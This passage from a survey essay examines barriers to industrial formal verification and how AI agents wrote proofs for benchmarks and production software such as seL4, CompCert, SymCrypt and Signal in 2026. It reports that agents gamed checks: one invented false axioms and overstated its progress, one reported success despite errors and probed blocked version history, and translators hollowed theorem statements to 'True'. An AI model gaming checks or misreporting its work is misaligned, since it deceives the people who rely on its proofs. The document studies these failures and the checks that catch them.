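*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) presented interviews, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, about the barriers to formal methods in American aerospace. The published paper, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, reports 31 interviewees from nine organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. They most often named education as a barrier, followed by tools and then what the paper calls the industrial environment, meaning contracts, schedules and changes of staff.

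The detailed answers bear more directly on proof labour. In the presentation of the *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, six responses mention a need for formal-methods experts and three say that the tools are not automated enough. Five say that the tools are not user-friendly, and four that they do not work with one another. More automation was not among the three most commonly suggested remedies, which were education, better tool integration and evidence that formal methods pay off.

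Garavel and colleagues gave their 130 experts a list of 17 obstacles and let them choose up to 12. The experts most often chose engineers' lack of training (71.5%). The limitations of academic tools and poor integration into the industrial design cycle came next (66.9% each), followed by the steep learning curve (63.8%) and developers' reluctance to change how they work (62.3%). Cost came 12th, at 26.9%, and slowness 13th, at 17.7%.

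The list did not include proof labour, so the answers do not show that it hardly mattered. The nearest option was that formal methods are "too costly, with no perceived immediate added value", and an expert who thought them costly but worth the money might have left it unticked. The answers to another question in the same survey favour premise 1. When asked what researchers should work on most urgently, 70% chose scalability, in the form of more efficient verification algorithms, which was the most common choice. On profitability, 58.5% expected formal methods to pay for themselves in the medium and long term and only 15.4% immediately, and ten comments attributed the wait to the initial investment.

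The obstacles also depend on one another. Engineers need training and face a steep learning curve partly because they have had to write proofs, so an agent that wrote the proofs would lower both barriers. It would help much less with managers who have never heard of formal methods (57.7%), companies that pay too little attention to quality and security (56.2%) or certification processes that don't properly accommodate formal methods (46.9%). Some researchers in the field argue that the tools can already handle many serious problems, so the remaining gap is largely a matter of changing how people think.

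Surveys of this kind also miss barriers that respondents never reached. A company that gives up on formal methods because none of its engineers can read a specification never learns what the proof would have cost. Its staff will name education as the obstacle, even if the cost of proof would have stopped them a year later. How often people name a barrier is therefore weak evidence of how much sooner adoption would happen without it.

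### The software that nobody verified

A stronger defence of premise 1 is that proof was so expensive that researchers produced very few verified components, and a company looking for one usually found nothing that suited it. In their 2017 list of recent breakthroughs, Klein and colleagues named ten verified systems, including two kernels, two compilers, a file system and a conference-management program. Their examples of real use were CompCert and seL4.

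Cost also determined what kind of software researchers verified. In the mailing-list discussion *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, Heiser (2009) wrote that verification was "out of the question for an OS kernel that isn't a microkernel". A company that ran its products on Linux could not have a verified kernel unless it rebuilt them on a microkernel. The same pressure applies to small kernels. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* observes that supposedly simpler or more modular alternatives to seL4 give up generality, performance or both.

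If proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's needs 100 times the effort, or 1,100 person-years instead of 11. Dividing the system into modules reduces the effort. If a specification of size *S* splits into *k* equal and independent parts, the effort for each is proportional to (*S*/*k*)², and the total to *S*²/*k*. Ten independent modules would therefore take 110 person-years, plus the work of proving that they fit together. These figures are only illustrations, because the studies measured individual lemmas, not whole systems, and the argument about modules is vastly over-simplified, according to the essay that makes it. Still, no ordinary software company would have considered a proof that took even 110 person-years.

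seL4 was slow to spread because adopters had to rebuild around it, partly because verifying the kernels they already used would have taken too much labor. If proof had taken less labor in 2009, someone might have verified a product that already had many users, and the verified version could then have spread as an ordinary update, as the cryptographic libraries did. The supply argument therefore explains why there were so few verified products to adopt, and why most of them were small or unfamiliar. It doesn't explain why customers were slow to adopt seL4 and CompCert once they existed, or why model checking took 15 years to reach industrial use.

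Premise 1 is therefore too strong. Proof labour limited what people verified, and probably slowed the spread of proof as a technique, but it did not determine how quickly industry adopted products whose proofs were complete. Cheaper proof would help most where it can verify software that companies already run, because they would not have to rebuild around an unfamiliar component.

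## How language models write proofs and how they score on software

Premise 2 is that AI removes most of the labour of writing proofs, for real software as well as exercises. By October 2026, language models could solve nearly all the short exercises in several Lean benchmarks, and they had proved thousands of lemmas from real verification projects. But a score means little unless the reader knows what the model was given, because a model that receives the code, the specification and every intermediate lemma has much less left to do than one that receives only the specification.

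### Three methods

In the oldest method, the model predicts one proof step at a time. The proof assistant keeps a proof state, which lists the goals still open and the facts available for proving them. The model reads the state and suggests the next step, called a tactic. The proof assistant runs the tactic, and a search program chooses which of the resulting states to work on next.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to seL4 and other Isabelle projects. Its models are small, at around 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, and were trained on pairs of a proof state and the step a person took from it, so a five-step proof supplies five training examples. When Isabelle rejects a suggested step, the program tries to repair it by substituting a common tactic or a similar lemma. Two tools then search for counterexamples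 and discard any state whose goal they show to be false, since no further steps could prove it. The program ranks the remaining states by the probabilities the model assigned to the steps leading there, and continues from the best one. If the search stalls, an older Isabelle tool called Sledgehammer searches the library for useful lemmas and tries to finish the proof.

In the second method, the model writes the whole proof, and the checker then accepts or rejects it. This suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model writes many proofs of each theorem and is rewarded for those the checker accepts, so nobody has to grade them. The model learns nothing from a theorem if every attempt fails, so the training theorems must not be too hard. Some systems combine the two methods. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao,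 2026), an MIT master's thesis, places AlphaProof among the systems that use reinforcement learning to train a model for step-by-step search. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

AutoReal, which Zhang and colleagues built for seL4, also writes whole proofs, but it was trained on examples rather than with rewards. The examples are about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with a generated explanation of what the step does. Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to track the proof state itself, because querying Isabelle after every step is slow on a project as large as seL4.

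The third method uses a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with little or no proof-specific training. The agent works on a proof as it would on any program, by reading the repository and editing files. Most of the high scores of 2026 came from agents of this kind.

### One agent loop, step by step

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a simple example, Aria, which runs Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on Rocq lemmas without human intervention. A small program around the agent enforces the rules.

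1. The program picks a lemma and sends a prompt that gives little more than its name.
2. The agent opens the source file and reads the lemma's statement, the definitions it uses and the lemmas proved before it.
3. The agent writes a proof into the file. The program blocks any edit that imports another module, adds an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or uses the command that tells Rocq to skip a proof. It also blocks shell commands that delete or build files.
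4. When the agent finishes its turn, the program checks the style of the proof, has Rocq's kernel check the file, and confirms that the agent has not dropped or altered the target lemma.
5. If a check fails, the program adds the error to the next prompt, including the step that failed and the goal that was open there. The agent then revises the proof, up to 30 times in all.

The rules in steps 3 and 4 are necessary because the kernel checks only what is in the file. If an agent deletes a difficult lemma or assumes it as an axiom, the file can still pass.

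Longer proofs also need a plan, so many systems split a goal into lemmas and split again any lemma they can't prove. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting alone adds little. On 100 advanced algebra problems, the model Claude Fable 5 proved 77 as a plain agent and 76 with automatic splitting. It proved 91 with the MAESTRO system, which diagnoses failed attempts and lets a coordinating agent discard part of the plan. In one run, the coordinator discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of them already proved, because they depended on a badly chosen curve.

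### Dafny, Verus and Lean

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) provides the baseline. Vericoding means writing both the code and its proof from a formal specification. The models received the specification with gaps for the code and proof, but no description in English. On most tasks they had five attempts, and they saw the checker's errors after each failure. Most tasks have solutions under 100 lines.

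| Tool | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the figures in the right-hand column, but no single model achieved them. A hand inspection of successful solutions also found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

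**Dafny.** The automatic solver helps explain Dafny's lead. On the older DafnyBench, a model receives a finished program and its specification and only has to restore the missing hints. The best single model rose from 68% in mid-2024 to 89% in 2025, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* cautions that DafnyBench tests only such local repairs. Writing the code as well is harder. Li and colleagues cite IDS, a 2026 system that used GPT-5.4 to write Dafny code and proofs from specifications. It solved 176 of 189 tasks in Verina, a set of small programming problems, and 65 of 77 in AlgoVeri. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *AlgoVeri*, specify the same 77 classical algorithms identically in Dafny, Verus and Lean, because one cannot compare scores from different task sets.

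Verus is newer than Dafny, so models' training data contains less of it, and its proofs must account for overflow in machine integers. The 2026 evidence on Verus is also thinner. VeriContest contains 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Given both the code and the specification, the best model in the original study wrote an acceptable Verus proof on its first attempt for only 13.95% of them. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean. Every current frontier model they tried proved nearly all of a ten-theorem sample. The low score may therefore be due more to Verus and the single attempt than to the difficulty of the mathematics, but ten theorems are too few to be sure. The problems are also small compared with real systems. Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes one Verus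 benchmark of algorithms that average about 30 lines of code and another, drawn from operating systems and storage software, whose tasks average about 950.

Scores have improved most in Lean, and most of the improvement came from the agent loop. In the thesis, Yao reran 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, again providing only the formal specification. Under the 2025 procedure, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5% a year earlier. When it could reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model and 95.0% with fifty. Yao excluded groups of tasks whose specifications were translated automatically or came partly from code scraped off the web, including a group of 603 tasks of which all nine models of 2025 together had solved 7.6%.

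In the original *VERINA* study, OpenAI's o3 had the best score for writing proofs, at 4.9%. Li and colleagues report that by 2026, Claude Code and Codex solved all 189 VERINA tasks with each of four models, in a single run per task and without MAESTRO. The agents received the formal specification and wrote both the code and the proof. On AlgoVeri, under the same conditions, they solved 69 to 71 of 77 tasks without MAESTRO, and MAESTRO solved 76.

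*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on the proof tasks in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. Its system, CoCo-Prover, proved all 161 tasks with each of two models, while those models' plain coding agents proved 92% and 94%. This was easier than the Verina test above. CLEVER provides specifications but no programs, so the researchers had another model write the programs, checked them by hand, and asked the provers only for proofs. In the 2025 baseline study, where models had to write the code too, nine models together solved 8.1% of the tasks.

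### Lemmas from larger projects

VeriSoftBench takes its Lean proof tasks from repositories on subjects such as compiler correctness. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that plain agents solved between 93 and 100 tasks in a 100-task subset. One of these agents fell from 99 to 87 under a stricter rule about axioms, so about an eighth of its accepted proofs relied on assumptions that a careful reviewer might reject.

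These tasks also come with supporting lemmas that people wrote. *VERIBASE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models without those lemmas, and their average success rate was 56.3%. It recovered to 77.0% with a replacement library that the researchers' system built automatically. One model reached 81% with that library, compared with 84% with the human lemmas. Knowing which lemmas to state is therefore a substantial part of the work, though models can evidently do some of it.

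Results were weaker still on Vero, where each task involves many connected proof obligations across a repository. Yao and colleagues found that plain coding agents completed at most 3 of 43 tasks, even though the code and specification were held fixed. CoCo-Prover, which records how the lemmas depend on one another, completed up to 26. None of these runs used the Claude models or GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have done better.

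**Rocq.** Kan and colleagues report that Aria proved every theorem in every set they tried, including all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for concurrent programs that share memory, and 217 Iris-based lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems for Rocq had proved between 12% and 48% of their test sets, most of which contained easier, sequential programs. The only set that allows a direct comparison is reglang, a library about regular languages with 318 theorems. Aria proved them all, while earlier language-model provers proved about one in eight.

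In each case, people had already stated the lemmas and put them in a workable order. Iris has been public since 2015, so the model may have seen many of the original proofs in training. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that were still missing from the Lean version of Iris. This is better evidence that it does more than recall text, although Rocq proofs of the same facts could have guided it.

**Isabelle.** The main evidence concerns seL4.

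| System | Test set | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Selene, with GPT-4 | 340 selected seL4 theorems | 27.06% |
| FVEL, with fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters | 1,077 seL4 theorems | 88 theorems, or 8.2% |
| AutoReal, with a fine-tuned model of 7 billion parameters | 660 seL4 theorems from all ten proof categories | 51.67% |
| The search system of He and colleagues | The FVEL benchmark for seL4 | up to 77.6% |

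AutoReal received each theorem's statement with the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, and its training data excluded the proofs of the test theorems. The search system also started from theorems that the seL4 team had stated, and it could use the project's library. The search system should be compared with FVEL, which used the same benchmark. AutoReal's 51.67% and Selene's 27.06% come from different theorems, and Selene's were relatively easy, with proofs of one to five steps. A third study, *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), retrieves past proofs whose states changed in a similar way and reports gains of up to 26 percentage points over earlier methods.

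He and colleagues also tested their system as an assistant to experts, and it cut their proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. That result bears directly on premise 2, but it covers only writing proofs for theorems already stated. These systems used small or old models, so a current coding agent might well do better on seL4. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its agent uses general-purpose models and proved 89.2% of a different set of software proof obligations in Isabelle.

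### What proving seL4 would cost

Xu and colleagues estimate what it would cost to prove seL4 with agents. They count about 70,000 proof goals in the verification, or about 140,000 counting every distinct goal in the project's history, since goals change as people correct the specification and update the code. They price each goal at $12.60, the average cost per problem of the agent AxProverBase.

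- 70,000 × $12.60 = $882,000
- 140,000 × $12.60 = $1,764,000

These totals may be no lower than the cost of people. They come to between $80,000 and $160,000 for each of the 11 person-years spent on the original kernel proof, which is within the range of what an engineer costs. The comparison is loose because people probably added many of today's goals after 2009.

The number of theorems and lemmas for seL4 is uncertain. He and colleagues give about 20,000, while Ahn and colleagues give more than 100,000. At $12.60 each, the total cost would be about $252,000 on the first count and more than $1.26 million on the second.

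A larger problem with the price is that it comes from mathematical benchmarks and applies one average to every goal. Many seL4 goals are trivial, and nearly 40% of the theorems in Selene's test have one-line proofs, but a few hard goals could still account for most of the cost. Numina, another agent that Xu and colleagues mention, has a budget of about $50 for a typical competition problem and $1,000 for the hardest. If 99% of seL4's 70,000 goals cost $1 each and the other 1% cost $1,000 each, the easy goals would cost $69,300 in total and the hard ones $700,000.

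The estimate also assumes that the agent proves every goal. AxProverBase solved only 54% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Even at the 77.6% that He and colleagues reached, people would have to prove nearly 16,000 of the 70,000 goals, presumably the hardest ones. Some goals may have no proof. Li and colleagues tested 600 obligations from NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from verified projects, and MAESTRO showed that 11 of them are false as stated.

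The number of goals is known only because people had already divided the proof into lemmas. An agent starting from seL4's C code and abstract specification would have to find that division itself, including the more than 150 invariants. It would also spend money on lemmas that turned out to be false or useless, which a price per finished goal doesn't include.

### Cheaper agents

Part of the cost comes from inefficiency in how agents work. Xu and colleagues explain that an ordinary agent edits a text file, runs the checker, gets an error with a line number, and then has to look up the surrounding code and the proof state. Each lookup is another paid request that includes the whole conversation so far, and each edit moves the lines below it. Their agent instead edits a tree of proof steps, each of which shows its open goals. On problems that both could solve, Amazon's Isabelle agent cost 2.3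 to 4.7 times as much as theirs.

CoCo-Prover saves money by first trying automatic tactics, which need no model, and using long reasoning only where simpler attempts are likely to fail. It can also prove a shared lemma once and reuse it. Without lemma planning, it cost 41.6% more and solved three fewer problems on a sample of 30. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models tested, it cost up to 30.9% less than the best competing agent on the problems both solved.

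CoCo-Prover's results on NTP4VC are a better basis for estimating the cost of proving software goals than its results on the mathematical benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it proved 268 of 300 goals for $241. The experiment allowed $30 per problem, so the 32 failures could have added up to $960. The average was therefore between $0.80 and $4 per goal attempted. At that rate, attempting 70,000 goals would cost $56,000 to $280,000 and leave about 7,500 unproved. This calculation still assumes that people have stated the goals and that seL4's goals are no harder than the benchmark's, but it suggests that $12.60 was too high for routine obligations by late 2026.

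AutoReal's model is small enough to run on a company's own computers, so the company pays no fee per request and can keep confidential code in-house. But it succeeds less often than larger models, and an expert has to handle each proof it fails to complete.

### What results in mathematics add

Results in mathematics suggest that agents can sustain long proofs. Li and colleagues report that MAESTRO proved up to 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without web access, it proved up to 34 of 48 theorems from recent research papers, while the best plain agent proved 25. They also cite OpenAI's announcements of a Lean-formalized result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and of proofs for more than 700 research-level problems.

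This ability transfers only partly to software. As Yao and colleagues explain, a theorem in mathematics usually uses concepts from an established library, and Lean's library contained over two million lines by 2025. A theorem about a program uses definitions that the program itself introduces, so the model has few earlier proofs about them to draw on. A program can also produce thousands of proof obligations, most of them routine, and it is not verified until every one is proved.

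Another problem with software is that the code, unlike an established theorem, may be wrong. In one AlgoVeri task, two models wrote the textbook version of an algorithm for finding the maximum flow through a network. The code passed all the tests that another agent had devised, but attempts to prove some of the proof obligations failed. An agent eventually found a network with a duplicated connection on which the code violated its specification. With Claude Opus 5, the system repaired the code and completed the proof. In such cases the agent has to decide whether to look for a better proof or change the program, and in a larger system either choice can affect many other obligations.

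## What AI-written proofs of production software took

Five projects reported in 2026 come closer than benchmarks to the work a company would have to do. In a benchmark, someone has already chosen the code, written the specification and usually split the proof into lemmas. The five projects cover a cryptographic library behind the Signal app, a C compiler, Microsoft's cryptographic code, Signal's messaging protocol, and a safety check in a language for smart contracts. Each report compares the agents' time with a figure for people working without them, but the two figures rarely cover the same work.

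### An elliptic-curve library in 11.4 hours

curve25519-dalek is a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic, the mathematics behind many digital signatures and key exchanges. A team at the Beneficial AI Foundation had already verified it in Verus, which by the team's account took three people five months of focused work. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, describe CryptoProver, a system that used the model Claude Fable 5 to prove much of the library again without access to the human proof. It finished in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model fees.

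The agent did not start from bare code. It received:

- the executable Rust code, which it could not change;
- the contracts of the library's public functions, meaning their preconditions and postconditions, in four modules;
- the definitions used in those contracts, such as what it means for a string of bytes to encode a point on the curve;
- a trusted library of arithmetic facts and specifications, with 48 axioms, along with Verus's own standard library;
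- a list of the modules to prove, in the right order.

The agent wrote everything between the contracts and the trusted library, including the proofs and the internal specifications, which state what each helper lemma assumes and concludes. This is fairly safe because the contracts are fixed. If an internal specification is too weak, Verus can't derive the contract from it, and the proof fails. A machine-checked counterexample showed that one of the agent's internal specifications was false, and the agent corrected it. Verus passed 2,031 checks with no errors, and the proof used no axioms beyond the 48.

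The human proof is in a public repository, so the model might have been trained on some of it. But the agent organised its proof differently. It wrote 196 proof functions, compared with the human team's 235, and only 88 of them share a name and a source file with a human one. They take up about half as many lines.

CryptoProver's supervision mattered as much as the model. With CryptoProver, the older Claude Opus 4.8 also completed the task, taking 62.3 hours and costing $856.55. Without it, Claude Fable 5 stopped after 7.42 hours and $1,117.17 and reported success, although the code still had five compiler errors and two verification errors. It also tried 38 times to look into the project's version history, but the sealed test environment blocked those attempts.

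Sun and colleagues warn against comparing the 11.4 hours directly with the five months. The 11.4 hours are machine time, counted after people had supplied everything on the list above, whereas the five months are calendar time for a human team that started without that list. The task also covered only part of the library. The part that the agent rebuilt has 235 of the human proof's 813 proof functions, fewer than a third.

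A separate experiment covered the whole library but gave the system every specification and lemma statement, so it had only the proofs to write. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the system proved 1,430 of 1,433 obligations for $748.02. It closed five of the eight obligations that the human team had left open.

Sun and colleagues tuned the system on curve25519-dalek, so they also tried it on code that nobody had verified, RustCrypto's implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. They wrote the specification themselves from the published standard, and the agent completed the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14. They chose ChaCha20 partly because it is small. Neither proof covers timing attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long the code runs.

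### Eleven invented axioms

An earlier version of CryptoProver shows what can go wrong. It started with 1,178 open obligations from the same library, with all the specifications in place. After 24 runs, 52.2 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library.

A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of the axioms were false for some inputs. The most extreme one had no preconditions and stated, in effect, that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. With it, the agent could "prove" the compression function correct whatever the function did. Five other proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in neighbouring ones.

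Verus's reports on the individual modules showed neither problem. The prompt had forbidden both, but no program enforced either rule. A program did enforce a third rule, against changing the specification under proof, and the agent never bypassed it in 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues conclude that rules are only suggestions unless automatic checks enforce them.

In fresh sessions, the model proved correct versions of all 11 properties for $45. Every invented axiom that the researchers traced came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own accumulated output, so the system now starts each module in a new session.

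It also applies eight gates. The number of open obligations must fall in every round. The agent may not add axioms, change the specification under proof, edit frozen files or the checking tools, read old source code from the version history, or use commands that make Verus accept a claim without proof. Every file it has edited must still verify. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gates stop only the kinds of cheating that someone has thought of.

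The $466.99 excludes the campaign in which they learned which gates they needed. Including it would raise the cost to about $1,900, still far less than three salaries.

### A verified compiler moved from Rocq to Lean

CompCert4Lean is a translation of the verified C compiler CompCert into Lean. From 11 August to 24 September 2026, one expert directed agents that ran first on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. The translation covers the path from type-checked C to assembly code for Intel and AMD processors. It has about 392,000 lines of Lean and proves all 4,908 of its listed obligations, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

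Wang and colleagues compare these six weeks with the several dozen person-years they estimate people have put into CompCert. But the agents could read the finished compiler, so they didn't have to work out how to define the behaviour of C, which theorems to state for each stage or which invariants would make the proofs succeed. A better baseline would be the time people need to translate CompCert by hand, which nobody has measured.

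Theorem statements are the most dangerous part of a translation. The agents translated the definitions and statements first and left most of the proofs for later. The project compiled, but the first audit, in which other agents compared the Lean text with the Rocq original, found 1,091 theorem statements that the translators had reduced to "True". A theorem that should have described the behaviour of a compiled program no longer did, and Lean would have accepted a one-word proof of it.

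The team completed 11 broad rounds of review before the main proof work began. The third round caught a definition that was logically equivalent to the original but lacked the induction principle that later proofs needed. The reviews still missed some errors. Agents trying to prove a theorem about floating-point numbers found a counterexample, because the translation had dropped two of the theorem's assumptions.

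The recorded total was 83.5 billion tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Most were cached text that agents read repeatedly, and the total excludes nearly 3,000 sessions. Review and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens, while the main proof stage used about 27%. Wang and colleagues think in hindsight that they could have stopped reviewing earlier.

The automatic proof stage left 471 obligations unproved, a little under a tenth of the total. The expert then ran guided sessions on individual files until agents had proved the rest. The expert sent 1,071 messages over the six weeks. The researchers classified 88.8% of these as organising the work, 10.9% as reviewing or discussing technical content, and only three messages as proposing a technical solution. The expert still had to know which work to organise, and could recognise a bad answer. A manager without that knowledge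 might have accepted the version with 1,091 empty theorems.

The evidence that the Lean compiler matches the Rocq one is the audits and a large set of tests; no theorem establishes it. In one test, both compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs after each of nine stages. As in the original, the proof does not cover the parser, assembler or linker, and the translation adds some unverified code to exchange data with CompCert's parser. The Lean compiler takes about twice as long as CompCert to compile a program.

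### Improving the compiler in Lean and in Rocq

Wang and colleagues then tested whether agents work better in Lean than in Rocq. Three models each had 24 active hours to make the Lean compiler produce faster programs without breaking its correctness proof, and another 24 to do the same for the Rocq compiler. The table shows how much less time the compiled programs took to run than programs compiled by the original CompCert. SPEC is a standard set of larger benchmark programs.

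| Model | 29 small programs, Rocq | 29 small programs, Lean | Ten SPEC inputs, Rocq | Ten SPEC inputs, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Lean did better in five of the six comparisons. GPT-6 Astra completed 106 full builds of the compiler and its proofs in Lean, compared with 40 in Rocq. It also added three new optimizations and proved them correct in Lean, but added none in Rocq. One of the three, loop unrolling, copies the body of a loop so that the compiler can simplify several iterations at once. Its proof has to show that the program still behaves the same through every branch, call and return, and the agent wrote it without help during the 24 hours.

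If this advantage is real, it matters for adoption, because older verified systems in other languages might benefit less from agents until someone translates them. But each model had only one attempt in each language. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek also had partly different test inputs in the two languages, and all the agents could tune their changes on the programs used to score them. The advantage may also not come entirely from Lean. GPT models had written the Lean version, so its structure might have been easier for them to work with, but this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek had no part in writing it and also gained.

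### Microsoft's cryptographic code

Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, from C to Rust. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet et al., 2026) reports on verifying the new code with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. Engineers can keep writing Rust for speed and compatibility, and the proofs apply to the Lean translation of their code.

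The project has about 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or 14 to one. Aeneas generated about 30,000 of the Lean lines by translating the Rust, and agents wrote most of the roughly 125,000 lines of proof steps. The essential part of the specification is only 2,827 lines, which people must read most carefully because they state what the published standards require.

About 7,300 lines of the Rust implement SHA-3, ML-KEM and AES, which Microsoft already ships in Rust or is moving to Rust. SHA-3 is a hash function, ML-KEM protects key exchange against future quantum computers, and AES is the most common encryption standard. Another 7,400 lines implement experimental algorithms that Microsoft doesn't distribute, and the rest model special processor instructions. For at least one experimental algorithm, an agent wrote both the Rust code and the proof.

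People built the tools, reviewed the specifications and approved the main theorem statements. The work on each algorithm has four stages. Agents help translate the standard into Lean, survey the Rust code, and write a theorem statement for every function, leaving the proofs open. After people have reviewed the main statements, agents fill in the proofs but can't edit the specification without human approval. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to pass by weakening a goal or adding an unsound assumption.

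Working from a published argument, an agent took less than an hour to write a 1,400-line Lean proof that a loop in ML-KEM eventually stops. The loop fills an array with random-looking numbers by drawing candidates and discarding any that are 3,329 or larger, so it might in principle discard candidates forever. Barbosa and Schwabe had argued that it must stop because the generator has a finite number of states and eventually returns to its first one, which contains enough zeros to supply the missing numbers.

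The work also uncovered bugs in the code. SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3, could return some wrong bytes when a program asked for output in several pieces. SymCrypt's engineers also found this bug independently by testing. Another bug, a wrong bound in a run-time check in ML-KEM, was also found independently by an outside audit. The most serious bug was in FrodoKEM, one of the experimental algorithms. A function that compares two arrays collects the bits in which they differ into a 16-bit number, then shifts that number to produce a yes or no. The code shifted it by 8 places instead of 16, so the function reported that the arrays were equal if all 16 bits were set.

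Ho and colleagues do not calculate a productivity gain, because both the tools and the models changed during the project, but they give two reference points. Their first proof of ML-KEM's fast method for multiplying polynomials took about six months. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to specify, program and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people took a few days to review the work. Conditions were easier by then, because the team had better tools and finished proofs of related algorithms to build on.

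The reported average cost of verification is a few dollars per line of Rust. If that means three to five dollars, verifying the whole code base would cost between $50,000 and $83,000 in model fees, excluding human review and the development of Aeneas. Prices are also falling. On seven difficult proofs, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost 2.5 times less.

The proofs assume that the Rust compiler, the translation from Rust to Lean, and the models of 11 processor functions are correct. They do not cover timing leaks, which SymCrypt relies on other tests to catch.

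### Signal's protocol down to machine code

On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. This project checked the compiled program, so the proof would catch a compiler error, whereas the other projects trust a compiler to translate the verified code.

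The program was a small test program built around Signal's library, not the Signal app itself, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It covers sessions and messages between two people. The theorems concern secrecy, authentication, and the protection of messages sent before and after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs hold only if about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description are correct, and that they represent low-level cryptography by contracts and assumptions. Those assumptions presumably include the elliptic-curve arithmetic that CryptoProver worked on, so the two projects seem to cover different layers of the same app.

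Researchers and several models wrote the specifications together, and experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents running on Google's Gemini models then wrote the proofs, audited the result, and marked about 1% of it for people to check. If this means 1% of the Lean code, the reviewers had about 65,000 lines to read.

The proof has over three million lines of Lean according to the summary of DeepMind's announcement, but over six million according to ETV Bharat. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* breaks the larger figure into 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million that relate each machine instruction to a model of the processor. Most of the length therefore comes from working with compiled code, where one line of source can become many instructions.

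The work took four weeks. DeepMind says such a task has historically taken teams of experts years, but it also says nobody had verified the implementation of a widely used protocol like this one before, with or without AI. The figure of "years" is therefore an inference from other projects. Tom's Hardware mentions twenty years for seL4, but those are person-years.

Google declined to disclose the cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). The researchers told Wired they had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. That work is part of Signal Shot, a public project that the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the Lean team launched in April 2026 to verify the protocol and the entire app.

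To test the method, the team put two bugs that had already been fixed back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the faulty version was insecure, so the specifications were strong enough to exclude two real mistakes, though the team chose the mistakes itself. The proof of the current code revealed no new vulnerabilities, according to the Wired article that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

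DeepMind's researchers report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam one has written oneself. In this project, agents helped write the goals and people reviewed them. The agents also chose which parts of the proof needed a second look.

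### A safety check for smart contracts

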